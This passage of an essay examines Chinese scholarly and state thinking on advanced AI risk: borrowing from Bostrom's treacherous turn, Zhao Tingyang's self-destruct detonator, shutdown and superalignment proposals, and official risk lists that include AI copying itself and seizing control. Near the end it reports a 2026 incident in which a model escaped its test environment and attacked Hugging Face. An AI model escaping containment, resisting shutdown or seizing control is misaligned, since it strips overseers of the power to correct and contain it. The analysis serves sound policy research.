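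The Chinese works address whether strong AI is near and worth pursuing. Liu and colleagues open with four Chinese opinions about AGI. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University thinks that the basic methods of present AI are flawed and that true AI is still very far off. The mathematician Xu Zongben expects autonomous intelligence to take several decades because it depends on unsolved mathematical problems. The other two opinions are Zhou's and Huang's from 2018. The authors were part of this domestic debate, since Huang alone wrote or co-wrote four of the 23 works. Liu and colleagues drew the claim that strong AI might turn against people from books in English.

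Ideas cited to Chinese articles may also have come from abroad. One of the articles describes American strategy for AI security, and another reports a declaration by 25 European countries. Liu and colleagues cite two Chinese articles for the rocket and the stock-market crash, but Tegmark tells both stories in *Life 3.0* and also uses the crash to illustrate a false assumption. They may well have found the examples in his book and then looked for Chinese sources to support them.

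They are open about the foreign origin of their subject. They say that China lags behind the international frontier in AGI safety research, and that Chinese academics and companies pay more attention to developing AI. Official experts had already traced the worry to foreign sources. A Chinese think tank's white paper on AI security, in DigiChina's translation (2019), begins its history of such concerns with Asimov's laws of robotics in 1942 and ends it with Hawking and Elon Musk in 2017.

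### How closely the text follows Bostrom

The wording shows the debt more clearly than the list of references. Liu and colleagues cite *Superintelligence* at least five times. They take from it the "treacherous turn", the moment when a machine that has obeyed people while it was weak becomes strong enough to stop. "Motivation selection" is also Bostrom's phrase, and the four methods that they list under it are his:

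- *Direct specification* means writing down rules or goals for the machine.
- *Domesticity* means giving it such modest aims that it limits its own activity.
- *Augmentation* means starting with a being whose motives are acceptable and making it more intelligent.
- *Indirect normativity* means giving it a procedure for working out what it ought to do.

The Chinese paper also matches Bostrom's book in its details. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to harm a human being. Liu and colleagues object that the law does not explain how to weigh one harm against another or how to define "harm" and "human", and that it leaves out animals and digital minds. Bostrom makes the same objections. The paper includes his example of a machine that has the goal of making people smile and achieves it by acting on their facial muscles.

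Liu and colleagues slightly change Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe, from a "plausible default outcome" to a default result that "will inevitably be catastrophic". They cite nobody for this claim and give no reason for dropping "plausible".

They also leave out the middle of the argument, Bostrom's orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. They call it a "reasonable assumption" that a superintelligence may betray humanity and move on to remedies. They therefore never examined in print the step from having goals to seeking power, which Thorstad and other critics dispute most.

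Liu and colleagues repeatedly tie the danger to the moment when the machine becomes conscious. In the standard argument, by contrast, a machine can be dangerous without any inner experience, because it only has to pursue a goal effectively. The emphasis on consciousness did not come from Bostrom. It fits Huang's interest in consciousness in 2018, and it probably has many other sources, including films.

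Elmgren also sees a resemblance between the three sources of risk and an earlier Western division of AI safety into assurance (checking what a system is doing), robustness (keeping it working in unusual conditions) and specification (telling it correctly what to do). The first two pairs match well, but the third pair match only loosely, because a badly specified goal can cause harm in a machine that never becomes conscious or rewrites itself. Since the first two are problems any engineer would list, the resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing.

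### What the confusion suggests

Elmgren also finds the paper rambling and sometimes confused. In one passage, Liu and colleagues recommend building AGI on meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, and say this can make the system easier to interpret and help it develop a humanlike consciousness. Elmgren objects that a general learning mechanism might be harder to interpret than several simple ones. The paper also uses "consciousness" inconsistently, since in this passage it seems to mean a useful ability to learn from few examples, while elsewhere it is what makes a machine escape control.

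In the conclusion, Liu and colleagues want AGI to serve people passively and not to learn on its own initiative, although they have just recommended a method meant to let machines acquire new knowledge automatically. Elmgren does not mention this contradiction.

Elmgren's other main example suggests that this kind of confusion is a sign of copying, though one might expect a copyist to be clearer. Liu and colleagues call evolutionary algorithms, which generate candidates at random and keep the best, a "feasible route" for giving a machine human values. They turn next to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward. Then, in what Elmgren considers a sudden reversal, they say that reproducing the way people acquire values would be extremely difficult and possible only by emulating a whole brain.

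The Chinese passage is less puzzling when read beside Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. His chapter on acquiring values discusses possible methods one at a time, starting with evolution and reinforcement learning. He then turns to how people acquire values from experience, and suspects that this process depends too much on the structure of the human brain to work in machines that don't copy it. The Chinese passage seems to summarize the chapter without separating the methods, so that an objection to one appears to apply to another. When Liu and colleagues bring up whole-brain emulation, they cite Huang's 2015 newspaper article. They seem to have combined a condensed version of Bostrom's chapter with Huang's older enthusiasm for copying the brain.

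Haste may explain some of this. The journal received the paper on 7 April 2021 and a revised version 18 days later.

The confusion by itself doesn't show where the ideas came from, because people can garble their own ideas as well as borrowed ones. A better test is whether Liu and colleagues considered that the argument might be wrong. Zhang Bo, Xu and Zhou had all given reasons to think that AGI was distant or not the aim of the field, but Liu and colleagues list these opinions in the introduction and never return to them. The paper shows little sign of independent assessment, though it does suggest that two prominent Chinese scientists thought the argument respectable enough to put their names to it.

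### Zhang Bo's different complaint

Zhang Bo came to worry about control for different reasons. He helped to set up Tsinghua's AI group in 1978 and spent two years at the University of Illinois in preparation. The 2021 paper presents him only as a sceptic about how soon true AI will arrive, but in his own talks he says that the flaws that make him sceptical also make AI dangerous.

Elmgren explains that Zhang divides AI into three generations. The first consisted of programs that followed rules supplied by human experts, which made them rigid and able to do little. The second, which includes today's neural networks, learns from data and can do much more, but it is fragile and hard to control or explain. Zhang wants a third generation that combines knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power to keep the strengths of the first two.

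In a 2022 speech, he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots' intelligence approached or surpassed their own. To his surprise, he said, they had already lost control while machine intelligence was still rudimentary. He called the problem "an immediate worry rather than a long-term concern".

"Control" means less here than in the standard argument. If a neural network misreads a road sign, its operators cannot explain the mistake or promise that it will not recur, but they can still switch the system off. Most of the harms Zhang had in mind at the time also fell short of catastrophe. He pointed to biased algorithms and deepfake fraud, and he dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons. He recommended laws and public scrutiny for deliberate misuse (滥用), and strict evaluation and supervision from research through to use for accidents (误用).

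Even so, Zhang's observation supports one part of the standard argument. Capable systems have spread while their makers still cannot guarantee what they will do. This gives us reason to doubt a possible reply to Bostrom, that engineers will have learned to control machines long before the machines become clever enough to be dangerous.

If fragility belongs to one generation of techniques, as Zhang's remedy assumes, a better technique could remove it and progress in AI would make machines safer, whereas on the standard argument progress makes a machine with the wrong goal more dangerous. Zhang has not settled firmly on either side. He has also said that people cannot have intelligent machines that obey completely, since intelligence requires some freedom and initiative. On other occasions he has warned that people will lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, and that AI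 with "subjective consciousness" could have catastrophic consequences. Elmgren thinks Zhang may mean by that a machine with lasting goals that understands its situation and can plan. If so, his view is closer to Bostrom's than his vocabulary suggests.

Barnett's test separates Zhang from the 2021 paper. Anyone who had read *Superintelligence* could have predicted most of what Liu and colleagues would say about motives and values, but could hardly have predicted Zhang's complaint that stupid machines are already out of control. He drew it from the failures of working systems, which researchers in any country could observe without reading Bostrom. He also has a commercial interest, as chief scientist of RealAI, which sells tools for securing AI systems. His early remarks therefore add fairly independent support to the modest claim that engineers do not fully control the systems they build,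 but much less to the claim that such systems will one day overpower people.

### No trace of Qian Xuesen

Cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, might be a home-grown source of Chinese thinking about uncontrollable machines. Its best-known Chinese representative was Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist who led China's missile programme and wrote *Engineering Cybernetics*. The field's American founder, Norbert Wiener, gave an early warning about AI in 1960, when he wrote that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

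The main texts show no sign of this lineage. Liu and colleagues cite neither Qian nor Wiener, and Elmgren's account of Huang's article and Zhang Bo's speeches mentions neither man. The closest link in the 2021 paper is a citation of an article that compares human and artificial intelligence using systems theory, a neighbouring field that Qian promoted in China. Liu and colleagues cite it only to explain why improvements in narrow AI will not produce AGI.

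Chinese AI researchers knew about cybernetics. Jiao, Yang and Han's 2019 review of brain-like computing, *类脑智能与深度学习的几个问题与思考*, traces the origin of AI to the idea of feedback. Jiang and Wang's *Intelligence Originating from Human Beings and Expanding in Industry* (2018), published in the same journal as Liu and colleagues, discusses control science among the disciplines that have shaped AI. Both papers treat these subjects as history and as a source of technical ideas, and neither draws a warning from them.

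Qian could still have influenced some of these scientists through their training, which would not show in a reference list. But even a clear influence would have come partly from the United States, where he wrote *Engineering Cybernetics* in English and published it in 1954, a year before he returned to China.

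## What have Chinese philosophical traditions contributed?

In 2018 Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, published a long essay on the dangers of AI, including a superintelligence that could end human existence. Ding had never heard of Zhao until a friend sent him the essay, but he devoted an issue of his newsletter to it, titled *The Bostrom of China?* Zhao's argument is less like Bostrom's than the title suggests.

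Zhao begins with four near-term worries. One is a paradox about self-driving cars, which he distinguishes from the trolley problem. The others are unemployment, people's growing estrangement from one another, and AI weapons. His long-term worry is superintelligence, and he sets out three conditions for living with it. People and machines would need unlimited energy so that they didn't compete for it. The machine would need a kind of bomb inside it that went off if it tried to alter its own program. The world would also need a new politics, which Zhao calls *tianxia* (天下), "all under heaven".

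### Why Zhao fears self-awareness

Zhao makes the case at length in his chapter of Song Bing's *Intelligence and Wisdom* (2021), a collection on AI and Chinese thought. He is not troubled by machines that outperform people, since every useful machine does so at something. He thinks people can control any machine that lacks self-awareness, however powerful, and that a machine becomes a mortal threat only when it acquires self-awareness and free will. He reasons that people are the most dangerous creatures on earth because they are free to choose any evil, and that a self-aware machine would have the same freedom and more power.

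Zhao doubts that progress alone will produce such a machine. He distinguishes a technological upgrade, which makes a thing better at what it already does, from an existential upgrade, which turns it into a higher kind of being. Many viruses and fish, he argues, have evolved to near perfection without becoming anything higher. He also draws on the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work he reads as showing that a mathematical system cannot reflect on itself until someone forces it to, as Gödel did. In Zhao's view, a computer likewise cannot reflect on or change its own rules unless scientists give it the means. According to Xuejian Zhou's *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, a review of Zhao's 2022 book, Zhao fears that a machine capable of reflection might invent a universal language as flexible as ours and use it to reinterpret and rebuild every program.

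Zhao's argument from Gödel is weak. Gödel built his self-referring statement out of the system's own arithmetic, so the system could already express it. Ordinary programs can also read and rewrite their own code. Zhao also predicts that a computer asked for the last digit of pi would calculate forever, but a present-day chatbot replies that there isn't one. These mistakes undermine his reassurance that people are safe for now, but they do not show that people are in danger.

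Zhao also departs from the standard argument, which does not depend on self-awareness. He contradicts Bostrom's view that a machine would protect its final goals. Zhao expects a superintelligence to have interests of its own and to delete any ethical code that people had installed, much as we would delete a virus, so he considers it pointless to install one. But he does not explain where these interests would come from if the machine's makers had not put them there.

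Zhao's chapter names more than a dozen Western thinkers, from Plato and Descartes to Kant and Marx. Only Turing, Gödel and Isaac Asimov have much to do with intelligent machines, and Zhao tentatively credits Asimov with the idea of teaching ethics to a robot. He doesn't mention Good, Bostrom, Yudkowsky or Stuart Russell. He uses the word "singularity" without giving a source, but by 2018 a Chinese reader could have picked it up almost anywhere. He therefore probably inherited at least the outline of the idea that a superior machine might rule us, but the reasons he gives for it are largely his own. By Barnett's test, his chapter is more informative than the 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues, because a reader of *Superintelligence* could not have predicted most of what he says. This is an advantage only if his reasons are good, and the main one depends on a doubtful reading of Gödel.

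### Energy, a bomb and a world order

In the 2021 chapter, Zhao sets out four safety conditions. The first is plentiful energy, perhaps from nuclear fusion or much better solar power. That would remove one cause of conflict, but a machine might still seek materials and computing power, or act to stay switched on.

The second condition is the bomb, now called the "Gödelian Program Detonator". Any attempt to modify or delete the machine's programming, or to remove the detonator, would trigger irreversible self-destruction. Zhao admits that this is a philosophical fancy and that building it would depend on science. The detonator also would not stop a machine that caused harm while following its original program, or one that built a second machine without a detonator.

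His third condition is that we consider what happens if the detonator fails. A self-reflecting machine might bypass it. Or the machine might malfunction and try to destroy itself after people had come to depend on it for survival, in which case a working detonator would be disastrous. He concludes that the only sure protection is his fourth condition, a ban on all-powerful AI that can reflect on itself.

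A ban needs someone to enforce it, so Zhao turns to *tianxia*. He wants a world constitution with three principles. The whole world would form one political unit, so that no country could treat another as an outsider. Governments would put reducing mutual harm ahead of maximising their own gains. Any change that made one person better off would have to make everyone better off, a standard he calls "Confucian improvement". Economists' usual standard, Pareto improvement, requires only that nobody ends up worse off.

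Zhao's remedy, *tianxia*, is much more distinctively Chinese than his account of the threat, but it adds nothing to the case that the threat is real, because whether superintelligence is possible or dangerous does not depend on the merits of *tianxia*. Zhao offers *tianxia* as a general answer to war and rivalry, with dangerous technology as one of its most important applications. This is a small reason for caution, since a writer who already favours a world order has a motive to take seriously any danger that seems to require one. The political theorist Ren Jiantao (2020) also worried about technological risk, but he drew on the German sociologist Ulrich Beck and recommended better democracy.

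Part of Zhao's political argument helps explain why a known danger might not be avoided. He says that individually reasonable choices can produce a result that is unreasonable for all, so developers may continue even when everyone would be safer if they stopped. He explains this with the prisoner's dilemma and the free-rider problem, which come from Western game theory and economics, and introduces *tianxia* only afterwards, as the solution.

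He also appeals to *shengsheng* (生生), an idea from the *Book of Changes* that means roughly the continued flourishing of life. He connects it with *zuo* (作), "to make", whose oldest written form he takes to show a foot pressing a farm tool into the soil. In his view, the ancients made things to secure a future, so no invention may put the survival of the species at risk. This rule limits how much risk to accept but does not estimate how large the risk is. Zhao restates it as the rational principle of avoiding risk, which a reader can accept without having read the *Book of Changes*.

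### Does Chinese thought make people calmer?

Others have argued that the same traditions make Chinese thinkers less afraid. Song, who directs the China centre of the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, says in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* that there has been "much less panic" in China than in the West about existential risk from AI. She gives three reasons.

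The first is that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not place humans at the top of the universe or in competition with the rest of it. The *Book of Changes* places people between heaven and earth in a single order, and Buddhists regard humans as one kind of sentient being among many. Daoist teaching has many immortals, so an AI could be just another superior being. Song reports that some Confucian and Daoist scholars have begun to think of AI systems as possible companions or friends. The title of Yao Zhongqiu's chapter in the Chinese edition of her book, as listed by the Berggruen Institute, adapts a line by Zhang Zai, an eleventh-century Confucian who called all things his companions.

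Her second reason is that the *Book of Changes* treats constant change as normal, so an uncertain future is less disturbing. Her third is that all three schools ask people to examine and improve themselves. Many Chinese philosophers therefore respond to talk of existential risk by looking for the fault in humanity, and doubt that people can build a moral machine before they become more moral.

Song qualifies the claim. She says many Chinese philosophers are deeply concerned about the loss of human autonomy and purpose. Confucians seem to be the most alarmed, because robots that care for the elderly threaten the family ties on which their ethics rests. She also says that respect for natural ways of life sometimes requires people to suppress AI. She offers no survey or count to show that Chinese people are calmer, so she is explaining a difference she has not established.

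Song's explanation also combines two kinds of calm. Many Chinese philosophers, she says, do not believe that machines will surpass human intelligence, a forecast that leaves less to fear if it is correct. Her points about immortals and companions concern how bad it would be if machines did surpass us. A Daoist who expected machines to take over and did not mind would give us no reason to doubt that they will. If Song is right about this second kind of calm, the silence of Chinese philosophers is weaker evidence about the size of the danger than it might seem.

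The same traditions can also support alarm. Zhao, like Song, criticises the modern habit of placing humanity at the centre of everything, though Song uses this criticism to explain calm. Zhao traces this habit from Petrarch through Descartes and Kant to the wish to remake ourselves as gods, and considers AI the most dangerous result of that wish.

Chinese mythology has also been used both to ease and to support concern about AI. The Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives* notes that supernatural beings in Chinese stories are often benign and mix freely with people, and suggests that a superhuman AI would therefore seem less like a rival. Zhao warns against creating our own Monkey King, the immortal in the novel *Journey to the West* who was so powerful that the gods could not protect heaven from him. They still thought him dangerous after he was imprisoned under a mountain, and he stopped being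 a threat only when he became a Buddha. In the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi*, a gardener refuses a machine that could water a hundred plots a day because he believes that ingenious devices produce scheming minds.

Big Think adds that claims of a natural sympathy between AI and Chinese philosophy can easily serve business interests and geopolitical ambitions. An investor or official who wants the public to welcome AI could use the idea that Chinese people do not fear it. This is a reason to ask for better evidence, though it does not make Song's explanation false.

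### Yi Zeng's hope for a moral machine

Yi Zeng, who compared a superintelligence's treatment of us with our treatment of animals, accepts both the danger and the ideal of harmony. The Chinese edition of Song's book includes Zeng's chapter "Building a Harmonious Society of Humans and Artificial Intelligence", alongside one by Zhao.

In an interview in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he says he expects a superintelligence to be more like a living thing than a tool, with its own consciousness and thoughts that people often could not follow. It might be "super-altruistic" or "super-malevolent". Even a small mismatch between its goals and human values could end in catastrophe, because its abilities would magnify the error. Developers now teach AI systems values by having people rate the systems' answers and training the systems to favour the ones people prefer. He thinks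 this method will probably fail with a superintelligence. Ideally, he says, the machine would develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself, and so move from complying with ethics to having a morality.

Zeng's account of the danger is close to the standard argument. He gives no evidence for the magnified error, which is the step Thorstad disputes. His hope for a machine that develops its own morality is more unusual, and it sounds like the emphasis on self-cultivation that Song finds in all three Chinese schools. But in the interview, Zeng does not cite Confucius or anyone else for it. His stated reason is that a superintelligence may become self-aware, and that rules imposed from outside would then not be enough.

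Under Zeng's remedy, a machine forms its own morality, so people have less say in what that morality is, and the machine may conclude that human interests deserve little weight. Harmony does not remove this difficulty. We could correct the machine only if we had kept some control over it, but Zeng thinks a superintelligence would be hard to control.

Zhao, by contrast, hopes that a superintelligence, if one ever appears, will have no emotions or values, because he thinks preferences lead to prejudice and prejudice to a desire for power. He compares such a mind to the Buddha nature and quotes Zhuangzi's remark, "I have lost myself". A mind with no preferences might be harmless, but it would have no reason to do anything, so a company would be unlikely to build one. Chinese thought is compatible with both Zhao's empty mind and Zeng's compassionate one, so it can hardly decide between them.

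### Yang Qingfeng and the imported remedies

Philosophers in China also work directly on proposals from abroad. Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, discusses four scientific responses to a superintelligence:

- "Scientist AI" is a proposal for a system that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. Yang's English abstract credits it to "Joshua", evidently Yoshua Bengio, and says that many consider it too idealistic.
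- Superalignment means keeping systems aligned even when they are much more capable than the people supervising them. Yang thinks its logic solid but sees a paradox in expecting the weak to defeat the strong.
- The data approach would feed AI models text that other models had written, so that their quality collapsed and progress towards superintelligence slowed. Yang calls this controversial.
- Distillation, normally a way to train a smaller model on the output of a larger one, would serve to weaken a superintelligence.

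The first two are well-known Western research programmes, and the last two rely on effects that machine-learning researchers everywhere study. Yang also discusses a philosophical proposal, the "Gödel bomb", which is almost certainly Zhao's detonator. It is the only recognisably Chinese proposal on the list, and Yang reports that its proposer has abandoned it.

Yang proposes that a superintelligence should treat humans as ends, the principle made famous by Kant. If people ordered it to shut down, it would shut itself down without talking them out of the order or copying itself to survive. This describes the behaviour we would want but not how to produce it. A machine that reliably put humans first would already be aligned, and Zhao's objection applies here too, since a machine with its own interests might discard the principle.

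The paper shows that Yang follows the international debate closely and judges its proposals one by one, which is a form of independent assessment. But he mostly assesses proposed solutions, and a scholar can do that without testing whether the risk is real. A second paper, *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis* (Yang, 2025), comes closer to testing this. Yang rejects the common picture of narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence as stages on one smooth path. He compares the development of AI to a rock with cracks that have not yet broken through. If such breaks exist, progress with today's systems is weaker evidence that superintelligence is coming. Zhao's distinction between two kinds of upgrade suggests the same, though neither man denies that a superintelligence would be dangerous.

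### Influence or decoration?

"Chinese tradition" is too broad to explain what any one of these people thinks. It includes Confucians, Daoists and Buddhists who have disagreed for two thousand years, and modern Chinese philosophers have usually studied Western thought as well. Han Shuifa (2019), a philosopher at Peking University, identifies the risk that a superintelligence could dominate, enslave or even eliminate humanity. As a humanist he remains hopeful, because he expects people to keep raising their own intelligence as they improve their machines. This faith in human powers is nearly the opposite of the attitude Song describes.

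The essay *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* ("How 'Strong AI' Will Change the World", 2016) gives another reason for calm. It argues that, under present conditions, AI could get out of control only as aircraft, dams or nuclear plants can, and that a machine that passed for human in conversation might still have no purposes or experiences of its own. These are standard themes in Western philosophy of mind. In Song's own collection, Chenyang Li welcomes the end of humanity's claim to be special and says Daoists are readier than most to accept it. But he also quotes Kurzweil on merging with machines, so it is hard to tell how much of his calm is Daoist.

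The setting in which these philosophers wrote makes the problem worse. *Context and Inquiry*, in Song's introduction to the volume, explains that the Berggruen project began its dialogues in late 2017, ran them for about eighteen months and gave every participant the same questions, including how new technologies might affect the future direction of Chinese philosophy. Zhao discusses *shengsheng* under the heading "The New Direction of Chinese Philosophy", and Li closes with a section on the same subject. A participant asked about Chinese philosophy will naturally mention it, whether or not it shaped his opinion of AI. The 2018 essay also appeared during those eighteen months, so if Zhao had already joined, an American institute may have helped prompt it.

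The simplest way to test whether a traditional idea affects an argument is to remove it and see whether the conclusion changes. Zhao would need a different political remedy without *tianxia*, so that idea shapes his proposals, but his warning would stay the same without *shengsheng*. The result is even clearer for Wang and Ma's *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, which argues that people and AI could live together in a "harmonious society" (和谐社会). The phrase sounds Confucian, but Wang and Ma support their claim with evolutionary theory, game theory and functionalism, the view that a mind is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of.

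An author's earlier work can also help show whether a tradition shaped an argument or only illustrates it. If Zeng had defended the moral claims of animals on Buddhist grounds before he took up AI, his question about how a superintelligence would treat us would look like an extension of that view, whereas it would look more like an illustration if he read about superintelligence first and added the comparison later. Song's broader claim could best be tested within China, by comparing scholars trained in the three traditions with scholars trained in other fields who expect AI to become equally capable. She would predict that the first group worries less, but her remark about the Confucians suggests that at least some of them worry more.

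## What does the Chinese state want from AI safety?

Chinese leaders called for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI for years before any of them was known to speak of AI escaping human control. "Controllable" (可控) is as ambiguous as *anquan*. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, notes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In the last sense, a Chinese-made chip is controllable because no foreign government can cut off the supply, regardless of how the program running on it behaves.

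Officials have since used more specific wording.

| Text | Key wording | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' long-standing slogan | "Safe, reliable and controllable" | National security and command over the technology |
| Ethical norms, September 2021 | AI "always under human control" | Human control of machines, in general terms |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Almost the same words | Human control of machines, in general terms |
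| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Oversight systems for AI safety | Large-scale public dangers, not political content |
| Standards committee's framework, September 2024 | A list of 26 risks | Political content, cybersecurity and loss of control |
| Xi Jinping's speech, July 2026 | "Forestall loss of control" | Loss of control, perhaps in a broad sense |

### From a slogan to a named danger

An expert committee at the Ministry of Science and Technology issued the 2021 ethical norms. Sheehan regards the phrase about human control as the first hint that worries about advanced AI had reached policy, but he notes that the norms were soft law from a single ministry. The binding rules of the time, issued by China's internet regulator, required "safety/security evaluations" of recommendation algorithms and deepfake tools, but mainly to stop politically sensitive content and protect citizens'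 economic and social rights.

When President Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, he gave much more authority to the rule that AI must remain under human control, but he did not make it more precise. A weapon that fires without an operator and a superintelligence that resists shutdown would both break the rule.

At the Third Plenum, the Communist Party's leaders set out economic and social policy for the next five years. Their decision contains one clause on AI safety, which doesn't name the danger. Sheehan infers the clause's meaning from its position, after passages on food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity in a part of the document about protecting the public. He is confident that it is not about censorship, because the leaders dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. Later commentary did not settle which dangers the clause covers.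 An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while an article in the Party's newspaper called for research into keeping general-purpose large models controllable.

In February 2025 the government added AI safety to the list of risks to monitor in its national emergency plan, which also includes animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, reports this as a step towards carrying out the plenum's decision. It also describes an essay on AI and national security from a think tank close to the security authorities. The essay counts developing AI more slowly than other countries as a risk, which implies that faster development can be a safety measure. Its list of risks also includes cyberattacks and deepfakes, but it does not explicitly discuss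 loss of control.

The national standards committee, TC260, was more explicit in its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), which it followed with a second version in 2025. Most of the 26 risks in the first version concern data, faulty outputs, cyberattacks and harmful content. The committee fears for "ideological security" and accuses "certain countries" of disrupting the supply of chips. It also warns that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The last risk on the list is that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try "to seize control from humans".

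That description is plainly of loss of control. The machine that gathers resources resembles the one in the standard argument, and the self-aware machine resembles those discussed by Liu and colleagues and Zhao Tingyang. The committee classes this risk as ethical, alongside discrimination and disruption of the social order. For the whole group, it proposes technical measures to filter data and check outputs for discrimination, and to equip AI in key sectors with emergency controls. A researcher at a government cybersecurity centre nevertheless drew attention to the framework's provisions on preventing loss of human control.

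According to Concordia AI, TC260's draft plan for safety standards, from January 2025, has the same imbalance. Some standards on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks were already approved and others were under development, but standards on loss of control and alignment were only planned.

### What Xi said in Shanghai

Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference on 17 July that countries need early-warning and emergency systems to keep AI under human control, and he called for measures to "forestall loss of control" (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). Arcesati says this is Xi's first known mention of loss of control (失控) specific to AI. He had raised the danger at a Politburo study session in January, but he was talking about future technologies in general.

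She doubts that the speech shows a concern with alignment. An essay published the day before in the Party's main theory journal suggests a broader idea of human control, which includes preserving people's own judgement and power. But she also notes that Xi distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which might mean that he was thinking of flaws in the models themselves. This clue is weak if Xi used "inherent" as the standards committee did in 2024. The committee included biased data, stolen algorithms and interrupted chip supplies among inherent risks, and put AI seizing control in its other category, risks from applications.

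The speech also served aims that have little to do with runaway AI. Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", which sounds like a complaint about American technology restrictions. He promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries and celebrated the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) count 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy.

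### From professors to officials

Company executives dominate much of the American debate on AI policy. In China, Sheehan explains, academics make up most of the government's advisory bodies, and officials consult them when developing policy. The phrase about human control probably reached Xi through academics. A committee chaired by Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, published it in 2021, and Xi used nearly the same words two years later. But he could have adopted the phrase without accepting the argument behind it, since hardly anyone would object to keeping machines under human control.

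If officials learned of the danger from scholars such as Xue and Yao, the officials' endorsement mainly shows that they found the scholars credible or the idea useful. It is not a separate opinion from the scholars' own.

The same scholars also built an institution, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. The idea came from abroad. In November 2023 Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Other countries followed, and the institutes formed a network that did not at first include China, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025).

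When Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute at a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed it. The next month Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, publicly urged China to create one, as ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* recounts. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete for the role, and websites appeared purporting to represent the Chinese institute. CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris.

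Concordia AI lists eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- three state-backed laboratories, the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- two think tanks linked to the government, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Center for Information Industry Development.

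Singer and colleagues single out four people behind it: Yao, Xue, Yi Zeng and Fu Ying. Fu, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, is not named on its website. Its telephone number and address are at Tsinghua.

### A place at the table

CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not seem set up to test models itself, though some of its members test them. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* dismisses it as a loose network with no secretariat or executive body.

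Singer and colleagues think the state supports CnAISDA mostly because it wants a role in global governance. The association's work is directed abroad, it places no requirements on Chinese developers, and the leadership's immediate priority is economic growth. Singer and colleagues call this explanation "likely" because the association's exact relationship with the government is unclear.

Even a government that took the danger seriously might have created a body with such modest powers. Singer and colleagues point out that a network spares the government from choosing among rival institutions, and Geopolitechs suspects that officials had not yet decided on their approach.

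CnAISDA's agenda also goes further than it had to for China to join international discussions of AI safety. France and India had announced their own institutes a few weeks earlier without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control. China could have done the same, but CnAISDA took up catastrophic risk. The most likely reason is that the scholars who founded it cared about the subject, since several had warned about it for years. The state may have wanted representation and accepted the scholars' agenda along with their contacts. If so, the agenda is evidence of what the scholars believed, but much weaker evidence about the leadership.

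### A low place on the list

In November 2025 CAICT, which sits under the industry ministry, published a report that ranks AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind them. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises the results. CAICT gives top priority to harms that are serious, likely and already visible in current systems. It ranks data leaks from chatbots in certain industries as a medium priority. Loss of control and machine self-awareness are a "medium-low" priority because, although they would be very severe, they are unlikely in the near term and depend on immature technology. CAICT adds that they need long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

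CAICT ranked risks by their near-term likelihood, which is a sensible way to decide what inspectors should do next month. It works less well for an irreversible disaster, because the priority rises only as the dangerous technology matures, and by then there may be little time left to prepare. The ranking is also little evidence for or against the view that loss of control will come in ten or twenty years.

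CAICT knew about the foreign debate when it made its ranking. Ding, who translates part of the institute's 2025 report in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*, notes that it cites a German laboratory's work on tricking models and Stanford University's annual AI index. The report also lists "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks of more capable models. Its four writers come from CAICT, an industry alliance and two ministries, including the Ministry of Public Security.

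Its tests suggest similar priorities. CAICT's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, covered a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". Ding found that the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucinations, or false statements that a model presents as facts. Concordia AI describes much more thorough work on cyberattacks. CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models and found that people without expertise could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. It also acknowledges that Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws and values, while foreign ones focus more on the dangers of the most advanced systems.

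Graylin and colleagues mention that in July 2026, eight months after the low ranking, an OpenAI model escaped from its closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was not a catastrophe, but it makes "low near-term likelihood" harder to defend for smaller failures of control.

### What the companies promised

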